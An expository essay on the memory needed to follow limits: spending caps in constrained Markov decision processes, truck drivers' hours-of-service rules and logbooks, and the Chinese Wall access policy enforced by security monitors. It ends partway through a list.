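Researchers study spending caps with *constrained Markov decision processes*. These add a cost for each act and a limit on total cost to an ordinary Markov decision process, and the agent looks for the plan with the highest expected reward that respects the limit. Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, $B$ for the cap and $H$ for the number of steps. A cap that must always hold requires

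$$P\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\Bigr) = 1,$$

while a cap that must hold on average requires only

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Bigr] \le B.$$

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the stricter kind of cap. One of their examples is a car with a limited tank, which stops when its fuel runs out even if it was expected to use less.

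As with the museum pass, an agent needs memory to get full value under such a cap. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), going left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a cap of three units, the agent's best plan is to go left three times and then right. Without memory, it can't go left even with a small probability, because it might do so four times in a row. Castellano and colleagues prove that an agent that sees its present state and remaining budget can do as well as one that uses the whole history.

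In that example the agent could also succeed by counting steps. McMahan and Zhu prove that knowing the step number isn't enough in general, even with one state, two acts and two steps. Suppose a buyer first receives a bill for 0 or 100 dollars, with equal probability, and can then spend 100 dollars on something worth $V$ to her. If she remembers the bill, she buys whenever it was 0 and gains $V/2$ on average, but if she doesn't, she can never safely buy, however large $V$ is.

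Knowing the balance is also not enough if some future costs are unavoidable. If the buyer must take a taxi home, and the fare is 15 dollars in dry weather and 25 in rain, she has to stop shopping when she has 25 dollars left. Castellano and colleagues show how to compute such reserves. Let $k_*(s,a)$ be the smallest budget with which an agent in state $s$ can take act $a$ and still be certain of staying within the cap. It satisfies

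$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Bigl[\, d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Bigr],$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that could come next and $d$ is 1 if the step could do damage and 0 otherwise. The agent prepares for the worst next state but assumes that it will then act as cheaply as it can. These reserves don't depend on what the agent has spent, so it can work them out once and store them with the rule text. Only the balance belongs in the progress record.

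A rule that takes little memory to follow can still be hard to plan for. If each item has a fixed price and value, spending the budget as well as possible is the knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu use this to prove that planning under a cap that must always hold is NP-complete. With two caps, it is NP-hard even to find a permitted plan whose value is guaranteed to be close to the best. Planning is fast when costs have few digits, because there are few totals to consider. For other cases, they round the costs, which makes planning manageable but lets the agent exceed the cap by a small margin chosen in advance.

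### When the cap must hold on average

An agent may not need to remember past spending if the cap applies only to the average. Castellano and colleagues cite a result from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It shows that under a cap on expected total cost, policies that depend only on the present state, and may choose actions at random, can match the expected return of any policy that uses the whole history.

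The reason is that expected reward and expected cost depend only on how often the agent takes each act in each state. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* write $\zeta(s,a)$ for this frequency, with later steps counting for less, and look for the best frequencies directly. If act $a$ in state $s$ costs $d(s,a)$ and the cap is $D$, the cap becomes a single inequality:

$$\sum_{s,a} \zeta(s,a)\, d(s,a) \le D.$$

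Any agent, however much it remembers, produces some set of frequencies. An agent without memory can produce the same ones by choosing act $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\zeta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \zeta(s,a')}.$$

The result requires that at least one plan satisfy the cap, and that reward and cost both be expected sums of amounts that depend on the present state and act. If the number of steps is fixed, the probabilities may have to change from step to step, so the agent may need a clock. For problems in which later costs count for less, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves that a policy for $M$ caps needs at most $M$ more acts than a policy that never randomises. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion for undiscounted totals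 over an endless run, under further technical conditions.

For caps on long-run averages, the 1989 paper *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a memoryless policy can be optimal if there are finitely many states and acts and every fixed policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. With $K$ caps, the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. If the process can settle into separate groups, there may be no optimal memoryless policy, as Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*.

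As an example, suppose the buyer has ten chances to buy something for 1 dollar, each purchase is worth the same to her, and her spending must average at most 3 dollars. If she buys with probability 0.3 at every chance, she meets the cap exactly. Her total then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that it exceeds 3 is

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{10}{i}\, 0.3^{i}\, 0.7^{10-i} \approx 0.35.$$

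| How she buys | Average spending | Chance of spending more than 3 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.3, no memory | 3 dollars | 35% |
| With probability 0.1, no memory | 1 dollar | 1.3% |
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps a tally and stops after three purchases | 3 dollars | 0 |

The tally has no advantage under the average cap, since both ways of spending 3 dollars are worth the same. Under a cap that must always hold, the tally gains the buyer 3 dollars of purchases. If she aims for a lower average instead, she gives up two thirds of her purchases and still occasionally overspends. McMahan and Zhu prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that an agent under a cap that must always hold never gains by randomising, whereas the buyer without memory here must randomise to do well under the average cap.

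An average cap makes the most sense when many people share one bill. If 1,000 such buyers at a company choose independently, their combined spending will nearly always be within 5% of $3,000, even though about 350 of them will each spend more than $3.

### Haviv's objection

A policy that satisfies an average cap can look wrong partway through. Suppose the buyer has spent 4 dollars after five of her ten chances. She is over 3 dollars, yet she keeps buying with probability 0.3. She would do the same if she had spent nothing, although she could then buy three things without going over 3 dollars. Applying the same average cap afresh at the halfway point doesn't help. If she aimed to spend an average of 3 dollars over the last five chances, she would buy with probability 0.6, and her average total over all ten would be 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 dollars.

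Without a cap this problem doesn't arise. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single policy that is best from every starting point, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that with an average cap there may be no such policy. In his example, an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half it goes to a dead end, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where it chooses between two options. Option $a$ earns 10 dollars per step. Option $b$ earns 20 dollars per step but puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time.

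Choosing $b$ breaks the cap when judged from the start, because the average would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the agent must plan to choose $a$. But an agent that started at $y$ would choose $b$, since 10% is below the cap. The agent at $y$ therefore has to turn down the better option because of a dead end that it has already avoided.

Chong, Miller and Adaska reply in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) that the possibility of the dead end has used up part of the cap. It contributes half of 20%, or 10 percentage points, to the average. That leaves 2.5 points for the half of cases in which the agent reaches $y$, so the cap there is 5%, and $a$ is the best choice under it. An agent that replans at $y$ therefore has to remember the 5% cap, while one that carries out its original plan doesn't. Similarly, a robot that promised coffee with a certain probability needs an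 updated figure when it replans.

Chong and colleagues doubt that this reply would satisfy Haviv, because it can also make a cap absurdly loose. In one of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average. If she doesn't win the lottery and lives sensibly, she is broke 20% of the time. With a 1% chance of winning, the updated cap after a win is $(0.3 - 0.99 \times 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2$, or 1,020% of the time. The cap then no longer limits her, and she can squander her winnings, only because she was so unlikely to win.

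Haviv preferred a cap that every run must meet. Such a cap would stop the lottery winner from squandering her money, but no plan can satisfy it in his own example, because half of all runs reach the dead end at 20%. Chong and colleagues conclude that a cap should apply only to what a decision can affect. At $y$ the agent cannot affect the dead end, so they would leave it out of the cap and let the agent choose $b$. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a limit on the remaining risk that keeps a plan optimal as events unfold, and tests it on Haviv's problem.

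The proposal to cap only the spending a decision can affect seems right for judging a single choice, but it doesn't suit a company that has to pay the combined bill, including the spending on dead ends.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

For a cap that must always hold, state augmentation works as it did for promises, with the remaining budget in place of the countdown. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the result is a standard Markov decision process, which dynamic programming can solve. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, adapted the idea to modern reinforcement learning. Their agent sees the state $s_t$ and a remaining budget $z_t$, which starts at the cap $d$ and changes after each act:

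$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

Here $l$ is the cost of the act, and $\gamma_l$ makes later costs count for less. In the experiments $\gamma_l$ was 1, so the update was plain subtraction. Whenever the budget is below zero, the agent receives a large penalty instead of its usual task score.

Sootla and colleagues added this to three standard learning algorithms and trained them to swing up a simulated pendulum while limiting the time it spent near an unsafe angle. All their test runs stayed within the budget, while methods that control only average cost exceeded it in some runs. On a double pendulum, those methods met the cap on average by learning to incur high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others.

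They also tested an agent that kept the penalty but couldn't see the budget. On the double pendulum, it was cautious, as a buyer without a tally must be, leaving much of its budget unused and doing its task much worse. On the single pendulum, hiding the budget did little harm. The test runs there began from nearly the same position, so the agent had spent about the same amount by any moment in each run, and a separate tally added little information.

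In a harder robot-navigation task, a few runs with this method still broke the cap, and the method doesn't prevent violations while the agent is learning. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reduces those violations by adjusting the starting budget as the agent learns.

Some recent work blocks acts that would exceed the remaining budget instead of penalising them. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025), this is enough to guarantee the cap because the agent can always do nothing, which uses none of the budget. *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026) applies the same idea to a program with a limited number of computing operations. Every choice uses at least one operation, so the program can work out the best plan for a budget of 1, then 2, and so on, with each plan relying only on those for smaller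 budgets.

A tally can also be redundant. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) studies how to train one language model to imitate another under a cap, and proves that including a budget in the state does not change the optimal values wherever the cap can be met. This is to be expected if the state is the whole text so far, because the model can then recompute past costs from it. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses a tally for a required minimum instead of a cap. Its method checks whether the amount earned so far, plus what the agent can still expect to earn under the worst plausible model of its environment, reaches that minimum.

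Under an average cap, subtracting each cost from the budget can give the wrong answer. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) explains why and proposes a different update, called soft budget-tracking. After each step, the agent's new budget is the least it can expect to spend from its new situation, plus any slack it had before. Suppose a traveller's costs must average at most 50 dollars, and there is a 50% chance that her car will need an 80-dollar repair. She can expect to pay at least 40 dollars, which leaves 10 dollars of slack. Soft tracking gives her a budget of 90 dollars if the car breaks down and 10 if it doesn't, which averages 50. If she instead kept a budget of 50 dollars in both cases, she could spend 50 when the car was fine and would have to pay 80 when it wasn't, for an average of 65. She therefore can't work out how much she may spend from her receipts alone,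 because her updated budget also depends on whether the car broke down.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that soft tracking keeps expected cost within the cap, though it can be stricter than necessary. They tested their method on three groups of simulated tasks, 38 in all. Where the environment was predictable, they used a version with ordinary subtraction. Costs in the three groups averaged 57%, 67% and 81% of the cap. In the last group, a rival method earned slightly more reward, but its costs averaged 124% of the cap.

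Yu and colleagues use a tally for long-run averages, even though they assume that an optimal memoryless policy exists, because their agent doesn't know how its environment behaves and so can't work out that policy in advance. The tally records how far the agent's past mistakes have taken it over the cap, and the penalty for further overspending grows with the tally up to a fixed rate. They prove that, with high probability, the total excess over $T$ steps grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. For a million steps, the tally can take about four billion values, so storing it takes 32 bits.

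### A clock or a divided budget instead of a tally

The buyer who wants at most three purchases could avoid keeping a tally by buying at the first three chances and never afterwards. She loses nothing by following this schedule if every chance is certain and every price is known, since the time then determines what she has spent. The schedule saves memory only if an external clock tracks the time, because counting the first three chances herself would take four states, the same as counting purchases.

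The schedule leads to fewer purchases than a tally when events are uncertain. Suppose the shop is open at each chance with probability one half. To be sure of never buying more than three things, she can name only three chances in advance, and the shop will be open at 1.5 of them on average. With a tally, she could buy whenever the shop was open until she had three things, and would average 2.93 purchases.

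She could also divide the budget in advance. With 100 dollars for ten days, she might put 10 dollars in an envelope for each day and never carry money over. She then has to remember only what she has spent today, which takes 11 states instead of 101, and she can work even that out from the money left in the envelope. But she can't spend more on the days when she needs more. If each day she has a use for either nothing or 20 dollars, with equal probability, she would usefully spend 50 dollars on average with the envelopes and about 88 with a single budget and a tally.

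A compromise is to divide the remaining budget again at each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit for each act based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the circumstances. In the simplest version, a buyer who spends nothing on the first day could spend 100/9, or about 11 dollars, on the second. This recovers some flexibility, but she again needs to know her total spending so far.

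### Two copies with separate tallies

A correct tally can fail to enforce a cap if it covers only part of the spending. Suppose a company runs two copies of a purchasing agent under a joint cap of 100 dollars, and each copy records only its own purchases. If each spends 60 dollars, both tallies show 40 dollars left, but the company has spent 120. Neither copy can tell from its own tally whether the other has spent nothing or 60 dollars.

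Copying an agent partway through causes the same problem. If an agent has spent 60 dollars when someone duplicates it, both copies remember that 40 dollars are left. If each then spends 40, the total reaches 140.

The company can divide the cap and give each copy 50 dollars. This guarantees the joint cap without communication, but one copy may run out while the other still has money. A cap on average spending is easier to divide, because the copies' averages add up to the joint average whether or not they communicate. If two copies each have ten chances to spend 1 dollar and take each chance with probability 0.15, their joint spending averages 3 dollars. It would average 6 if each copy used 0.3, the probability a single buyer would use.

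Yu and colleagues mention work from 2024 and 2026 in which several agents adapt to a changing penalty on costs, which acts as a price. The original single-agent method guarantees the cap only in the long run and on average, so an agent may still overspend in the meantime.

For a joint cap that must always hold, the copies can share one external record, but checking the balance and subtracting the price must happen as a single step. Otherwise, if 40 dollars are left and both copies check the balance at the same moment, they may each spend 30 dollars and exceed the cap by 20. With a single step, the second copy would see only 10 dollars left. A prepaid card with one balance works this way if the issuer handles payments one at a time and declines any that exceed what is left. Neither copy then needs a tally to stay within the cap.

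## A limit on hours worked in any eight days

Some limits apply to every period of a given length, whenever it begins, unlike a monthly spending cap, which resets on a fixed date. Old amounts keep dropping out of the total as new ones come in. Part 395 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations limits truck drivers' hours this way. Drivers may not drive after 70 hours on duty in any eight consecutive days if their company runs trucks every day of the week, or after 60 hours in any seven consecutive days if it doesn't.

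The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) writes and enforces these rules, and explains them in its *Interstate Truck Driver's Guide to Hours of Service* (2022). On-duty time includes loading, fuelling, waiting for a dispatcher and paid work for anyone else, even a part-time job in a restaurant. A driver who reaches the limit must stop driving but may continue doing other work. In June 2026, FMCSA's *Rescinding the Requirement for Electronic Logging Device Operator's Manual* (2026) amended Part 395 to remove a paperwork requirement, but did not change the limits.

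### Why the total is not enough

Suppose two drivers, Ruth and Omar, are on the 70-hour schedule. Each has worked 60 hours over the past seven days without a long rest. From day 8 on, both work every hour they can before they would have to stop driving.

| | Hours on days 1 to 7 | Total | Hours free on day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 12, 11, 10, 9, 7, 6, 5 | 60 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
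| Omar | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

On day 8 Ruth and Omar can work the same number of hours. At midnight day 1 leaves the eight-day window, and Ruth gets back 12 hours while Omar gets back only 5. Over the three days she can work 33 hours and he can work 21. The buyer needed only a running total for her spending cap, but Ruth and Omar have the same running total and their histories are not equivalent.

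A day off can also free up fewer hours than a driver expects. In FMCSA's example, a driver has worked 67 hours by the second Sunday. On Monday the oldest day drops out of the eight-day total, but it was a day off, so she regains no hours. She works 6 hours and reaches 73, which is legal only if she does no driving in the last three hours.

At the start of a day, a driver therefore needs seven figures, one for each of the previous seven days. In whole hours each figure has 25 possible values, from 0 to 24, so there are $25^7$ combinations, or about 6.1 billion, and remembering one of them takes

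$$7 \log_2 25 \approx 32.5 \text{ bits}.$$

During the day she must also count today's hours, which adds nearly 5 bits. The total alone would take between 7 and 8 bits.

The 33 bits are a maximum, because some combinations of daily hours are equivalent. Suppose a driver worked 27 hours over the last six days and either 3 or 5 hours on the day before those. Even 24 hours of work today would leave her below 70, and the oldest day drops out at midnight, so she can forget whether she worked 3 or 5 hours that day. She also wouldn't need to remember the seven figures if she never worked more than 8.75 hours a day, an eighth of 70, but she would lose flexibility just as the buyer does with daily envelopes.

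### Rests that let a driver forget

A truck driver can reset their count of hours to zero by taking 34 consecutive hours off duty. The regulation, reprinted in FindLaw's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*, allows any period of eight consecutive days to end where such a rest begins, so hours worked before the rest no longer count. After the rest, Ruth and Omar would each have 70 hours available, and their histories would be equivalent, at least for this limit.

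To use the restart, a driver needs to know when her current rest began. She must also keep her seven figures until the rest reaches 34 hours and clears them, because all her old hours still count if a dispatcher calls her back to work after 33.

The restart also gets her back on the road sooner. Suppose she works from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. for five days and reaches 70 hours. With the restart, she can drive again at 6 a.m. on day 7. Without it, she would wait until day 9, when the first 14 hours drop out of the total. Bus drivers have to wait this way because eCFR's *Maximum driving time for passenger-carrying vehicles* (current to August 2026) sets the same limits of 60 and 70 hours for them but contains no 34-hour restart.

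This kind of reset also helps when a driver has lost track of her past hours. A truck driver who doesn't know how many hours she worked last week can rest for 34 hours and know that her total is zero. A bus driver on the 70-hour schedule would need seven full days off to be equally sure.

Under an earlier version of the restart, drivers still had to remember when their last one began. The 2014 regulation, archived by govinfo (2014), barred a driver from using another restart until 168 hours after the last one began, so two drivers who had both just rested for 34 hours could be in different positions. A driver who took two long rests within 168 hours also had to write in her log which one she was using as the restart. The paragraph that contained these rules is now blank.

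Shorter rests clear smaller parts of the record. After ten hours off, a truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work. Another ten hours off clears both counts. After 8 hours of driving, she must also take a 30-minute break from driving, which clears only the count of driving hours since her last break.

She can split the ten hours into two rests, provided she spends at least seven consecutive hours in the truck's sleeper berth and rests for at least two more at another time. Unlike an unbroken rest, a split one leaves some of her earlier work counting towards the daily limits. In another of the guide's examples, a driver starts at midnight, rests from 7 to 10 a.m. and sleeps from 3 to 10 p.m. The two rests add up to ten hours, but the new count begins at 10 a.m., when the first rest ended. At 10 p.m. she can forget what she did before 7 a.m., but she must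 still count her work between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m.

Two pilot programs will test looser daily rules that would require drivers to keep track of more. At present, a driver who starts work at 6 a.m. only has to remember that she can't drive after 8 p.m. In one pilot, described in an August bulletin (FMCSA, 2026), drivers will be able to pause the 14-hour period for up to three hours a day, so they will also need to know how much of the pause they have used. The other will allow any split of the ten hours that includes at least five consecutive hours in the sleeper berth. The agency tried each program on nine drivers in 2026 and plans to enrol 256 in each in 2027. *Rethinking the clock* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in October the agency published its plans for collecting the pilots' data. Neither pilot changes the 60-hour and 70-hour limits.

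### Counting over any moving window

Truck drivers need to remember so little under their rule partly because hours drop out of the eight-day window a whole day at a time. Each driver's log covers 24-hour periods that begin at a time her company chooses, according to the regulation as reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance firm. If hours dropped out one by one instead, a driver would have to know, for each of the last 192 hours, whether she had worked.

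Counting by whole days also changes what the rule allows. Suppose a driver works from noon to midnight on day 1 and for 58 hours over the next seven days, finishing by 2 p.m. on day 8. At midnight the first 12 hours drop out of the count, and she works from then until noon. She has kept the rule but worked 82 hours in 192 consecutive hours.

*Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows* (Datar, Gionis, Indyk and Motwani, 2002) analyzes the general problem of counting how many of the last $N$ steps in a stream contained an event. An exact count takes about $N$ bits of memory. If the events stop, the count falls by one whenever an old event leaves the window, so the later counts reveal where every event was. Each of the $2^N$ possible windows must therefore leave the counter in a different memory state, which takes at least $N$ bits.

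An approximate count is far cheaper. To keep the relative error below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to use

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log^2 N\right)$$

bits, where $O$ hides a constant factor. For a window of a million steps and an error of 10%, the expression inside the brackets is about 4,000, compared with a million bits for an exact count. Datar and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it makes random choices. They extend the approach to sums of whole numbers, such as hours or dollars.

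Their method puts events into buckets. For each bucket it stores only how many events the bucket holds and when the newest of them happened. In a simple version with at most two buckets of each size, a counter does the following at each step:

1. Discard the oldest bucket if its newest event has left the window.
2. If there is a new event, put it in a new bucket of size 1.
3. If three buckets now have the same size, merge the two oldest of them into one of twice the size, and repeat this for the larger sizes if necessary.
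4. Estimate the count by adding up the buckets, but count only half of the oldest one if it holds more than one event.

In the following example the window is eight steps long. Events happen at steps 1 to 7 and then stop. "2@6" means a bucket of two events, the newest of which happened at step 6.

| Step | Buckets, newest first | Estimate | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1@1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1@2, 1@1 | 2 | 2 |
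| 3 | 1@3, 2@2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1@4, 1@3, 2@2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1@5, 2@4, 2@2 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 1@6, 1@5, 2@4, 2@2 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 1@7, 2@6, 4@4 | 5 | 7 |
| 11 | 1@7, 2@6, 4@4 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 1@7, 2@6 | 2 | 3 |

The counter merges buckets twice at step 7. The new event makes three buckets of size 1, so the counter merges two of them. That makes three buckets of size 2, so it merges two of those into one of size 4. By step 11, three of the four events in the oldest bucket have left the window, but the counter can't detect this because it stored only the time of the newest. At step 12 that event leaves too, and the counter deletes the bucket.

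All the uncertainty is in the oldest bucket. If it holds $C$ events, the estimate is off by at most $C/2$. There is always at least one bucket of each smaller size, and together these hold at least $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + C/2 = C - 1$ events. At least one event in the oldest bucket is still in the window, so the true count is at least $C$ and the error is at most 50%. Allowing more buckets of each size reduces the error. The number of buckets and the length of each time stamp both grow with $\log N$, which gives the $\log^2 N$.

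An estimate that can be too low cannot reliably enforce a strict limit. An agent could avoid underestimating by counting the oldest bucket in full, but at step 11 it would then count seven events when there were only four. For truck drivers, the exact record takes only 33 bits, so the memory saved would not justify the error. The method is more useful for something like a network monitor that handles millions of messages.

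Enforcing a small limit exactly takes little memory, even over a long window. A courier limited to five deliveries in any 24 hours needs to remember only the times of her last five. She may make another once the earliest of those five is at least 24 hours old.

### An easier rule that allows more

Engineers often limit rates with a *token bucket*, which has nothing to do with the buckets above except the name. It holds up to $B$ tokens and refills at a steady rate $r$. Each unit of use removes one token, and an agent may not act if there are too few left. The only things to store are the level $\ell$ and the time $t$ of the last update, because the new level is

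$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(B,\ \ell_{\text{old}} + r\,(t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})\bigr).$$

For truck drivers, a natural choice would be a bucket that holds 70 hours and refills at 8.75 hours a day, or 70 hours every eight days. Measured in quarter hours, the bucket has 281 possible levels, so storing the level takes just over 8 bits, about a quarter of what the seven daily figures take.

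But this bucket allows much more work than the real rule does. Suppose a driver starts with a full bucket and works 14 hours a day. She gets back 8.75 hours each day, so the level falls by 5.25. After eight days she has worked 112 hours and still has 28 left. Under the real rule, she would have to stop driving after the fifth day, at 70 hours.

A smaller bucket can guarantee the strict limit. An agent can use at most $B + 8r$ hours over eight days, so a bucket that holds 35 hours and refills at 4.375 hours a day never permits more than 70. But it also forbids many schedules that the real rule allows. A driver couldn't work four 14-hour days in a row, and she could average only 4.375 hours a day in the long run, half of what the law permits. No choice of $B$ and $r$ reproduces the moving window, because the bucket's level doesn't record when old hours will leave the window.

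A fixed eight-day period with one running total would be simpler still, but it has a similar flaw. A driver could work five 14-hour days at the end of one period and five more at the start of the next, which again puts 112 hours into eight consecutive days. Someone who picks a token bucket or a fixed period because it is easier to program has changed the rule, and should check whether the extra bursts matter. They are often harmless in network traffic, but the limit on drivers' hours exists to prevent them because they leave drivers tired.

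### What the logbook adds

Most drivers must record their hours with an electronic logging device, so the law doesn't rely on their memory. The device connects to the truck's engine and records when the truck is moving. The log divides each day into driving, other work, time in the sleeper berth and time off duty. Drivers must normally carry the previous seven days' logs and keep today's up to date to the last change of duty, as the North Dakota State Patrol tells them. Together, these logs contain the seven earlier daily figures and today's.

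The law lets a driver who has just started interstate work show a signed statement of her total hours for the preceding seven days instead of her hours for each day. If Ruth and Omar each joined a new company on day 8 with such a statement, the company would know that each could work 10 hours that day, but not that Ruth could work 12 hours on day 9 and Omar only 5. Until it had its own records or had given the driver a 34-hour rest, the company would have to assume, to be safe, that none of the 60 hours had dropped out of the eight-day total.

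The limit also applies to a driver's total hours across all the companies that use her services, according to CustomsMobile's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*, a reprint checked in February 2026. Two companies with separate records could each believe that she had hours left, just as two copies of a purchasing agent can overspend a shared cap. A single log that she takes from company to company avoids this, provided she enters the work that the device cannot detect, such as evening shifts in a restaurant.

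An inspector who stops the truck needs more information than the driver does. Only driving past the limit is illegal, so daily totals can't show whether the driver of the 73-hour week broke the rule. The inspector has to see whether she was driving during the last three hours. The log also includes details that don't affect the limit, such as the miles driven, the truck's number, the shipping documents and the town where each change of duty happened, and these make false entries easier to catch. If a log shows 390 miles and three hours of driving, the driver would have had to average 130 miles an hour. A record of only 33 bits would contain nothing to check the hours against.

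Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports that in November 2026 FMCSA took 133 devices off its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. Some of their logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which made driving times look shorter. The agency alleged that some providers let companies phone a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while their trucks were on the road. False rest periods are especially effective under this rule, because 34 invented hours off duty remove a week of real work from the driver's count. Manufacturers currently certify their own devices, and the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants outside certification instead.

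*ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a study by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors. The study found higher crash rates among companies that inspectors had caught with falsified logs. That doesn't prove that the extra hours caused the crashes, since a company that fakes its logs may also neglect its brakes.

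In June 2026, FMCSA stopped requiring drivers to carry the device's printed manual in the truck. Inspectors had found more than 3,000 drivers without one in 2024. A manual, like the text of a rule, can be kept anywhere, and the agency has a copy of every one on its website. The driver must still carry the record of her hours, along with instructions for sending it to an inspector.

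## A rule against advising two competing clients

Under some rules an act counts forever, unlike a truck driver's hours, which stop counting after eight days. For example, an adviser at a financial firm who has seen one client bank's confidential plans must not advise a rival bank. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this practice into a rule that a computer can check. In the UK, the Stock Exchange's requirements for Chinese walls had the force of law.

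The rule sorts companies into groups of competitors, usually by industry. The adviser may open a company's files if she has opened them before, or if she has never opened the files of another company in its industry. She can therefore choose any company first in each industry, but she can't open its competitors' files afterward. It doesn't matter whether she chooses a bank before or after an oil company, but if she wants to see two oil companies, she can see only the one she opens first.

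### Three records of the same past

Suppose the firm's clients are four banks, four oil companies and four airlines. An adviser opens Bank 2's files, then Airline 1's, then Bank 2's again. The firm could record this in three ways.

| Record | Contents | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | Bank 2, Airline 1, Bank 2 | About 3.6 bits per entry, with no upper limit |
| Set of companies seen | Yes or no for each of the twelve | 12 bits |
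| Minimal record | Bank 2, no oil company, Airline 1 | Just under 7 bits |

After a thousand entries the log takes nearly 3,600 bits. The set never takes more than 12, but most of its 4,096 possible values contain two competitors and can't arise if she keeps the rule. In each industry she has seen either nobody or exactly one of four companies, which makes five possibilities, so the minimal record has

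$$5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$$

states. No two of them can merge. If two states differ in banking, there is some bank whose files she may open in one state and not in the other. An auditor needs a 126th state for a broken rule, which still fits in 7 bits. Keeping the order would cost a little more. A log that lists each client only once, in the order she first saw them, has 493 possible values, or nearly 9 bits.

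An adviser who forgets which bank she has seen has the same problem as the patient who must not mix two drugs. She cannot simply assume the strictest possible history, because no single history forbids everything the others forbid. To be safe, she has to avoid every bank, including her own client. She also cannot safely find out by trying the files one after another. If she has seen no bank, the first attempt will succeed and commit her to that bank, so she needs a record that she can read without adding to it.

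Brewer and Nash keep this record in a table with a row for each person and a column for each file. They also work out how many advisers a firm needs. If an industry has four companies, the firm needs at least four advisers, and more if two of the four pick the same bank.

### Why a list of permitted clients is not enough

The firm could try to do without a record by giving each adviser a list of one company from each industry in advance. There are $4^3 = 64$ such lists. An adviser who sticks to her list never has to know what she has already seen, because the list is part of the rule text and doesn't change.

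Brewer and Nash consider this arrangement because it is the only way to fit their rule into the Bell–LaPadula model, a model of military security in which access depends on fixed clearances. They object that it takes away the adviser's free choice and fails when plans change. Suppose her list includes Bank 1, and the colleague who advises Bank 2 falls ill. Her manager can move her to Bank 2 only if she hasn't yet opened Bank 1's files, and the list doesn't show whether she has.

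A record of who opened which files also misses information copied from one file to another. Suppose Ann advises Oil 1 and Bank 1, while Ben advises Oil 2 and Bank 1. If Ann copies something from Oil 1's files into Bank 1's, Ben can read it there, and his record still shows no conflict. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential data. This rule needs no extra memory, but it is very restrictive. Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that under this rule a person can write to only one file, and only early on. Kessler's version instead adds walls as information moves, so the system has to remember which conflicts it has added.

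### What a monitor can enforce

In all these versions, a computer keeps the record and refuses access regardless of what the adviser remembers. Such a separate mechanism is called a *monitor*. It watches an agent's actions, keeps its own memory state, and blocks or reports violations. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step before the agent takes it and can only respond by stopping the agent.

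Schneider describes such monitors as *security automata*. They resemble finite automata, except that they may have infinitely many states and their tables have no entry for a forbidden step. Before each step, the monitor checks for an entry that matches the step and the monitor's current state. If there is one, the agent takes the step and the monitor moves to its next state. Otherwise the monitor stops the agent.

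In Schneider's first example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the first state the program may do anything, and reading a file moves the monitor to the second, where the program may do anything except send. A monitor for the adviser works the same way with 125 states. It doesn't need to receive events that leave its state unchanged, such as her tenth visit to Bank 2's files.

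A rule has to meet three conditions before any such monitor can enforce it:

1. The rule judges each run of events on its own, without comparing it to other runs that might have happened.
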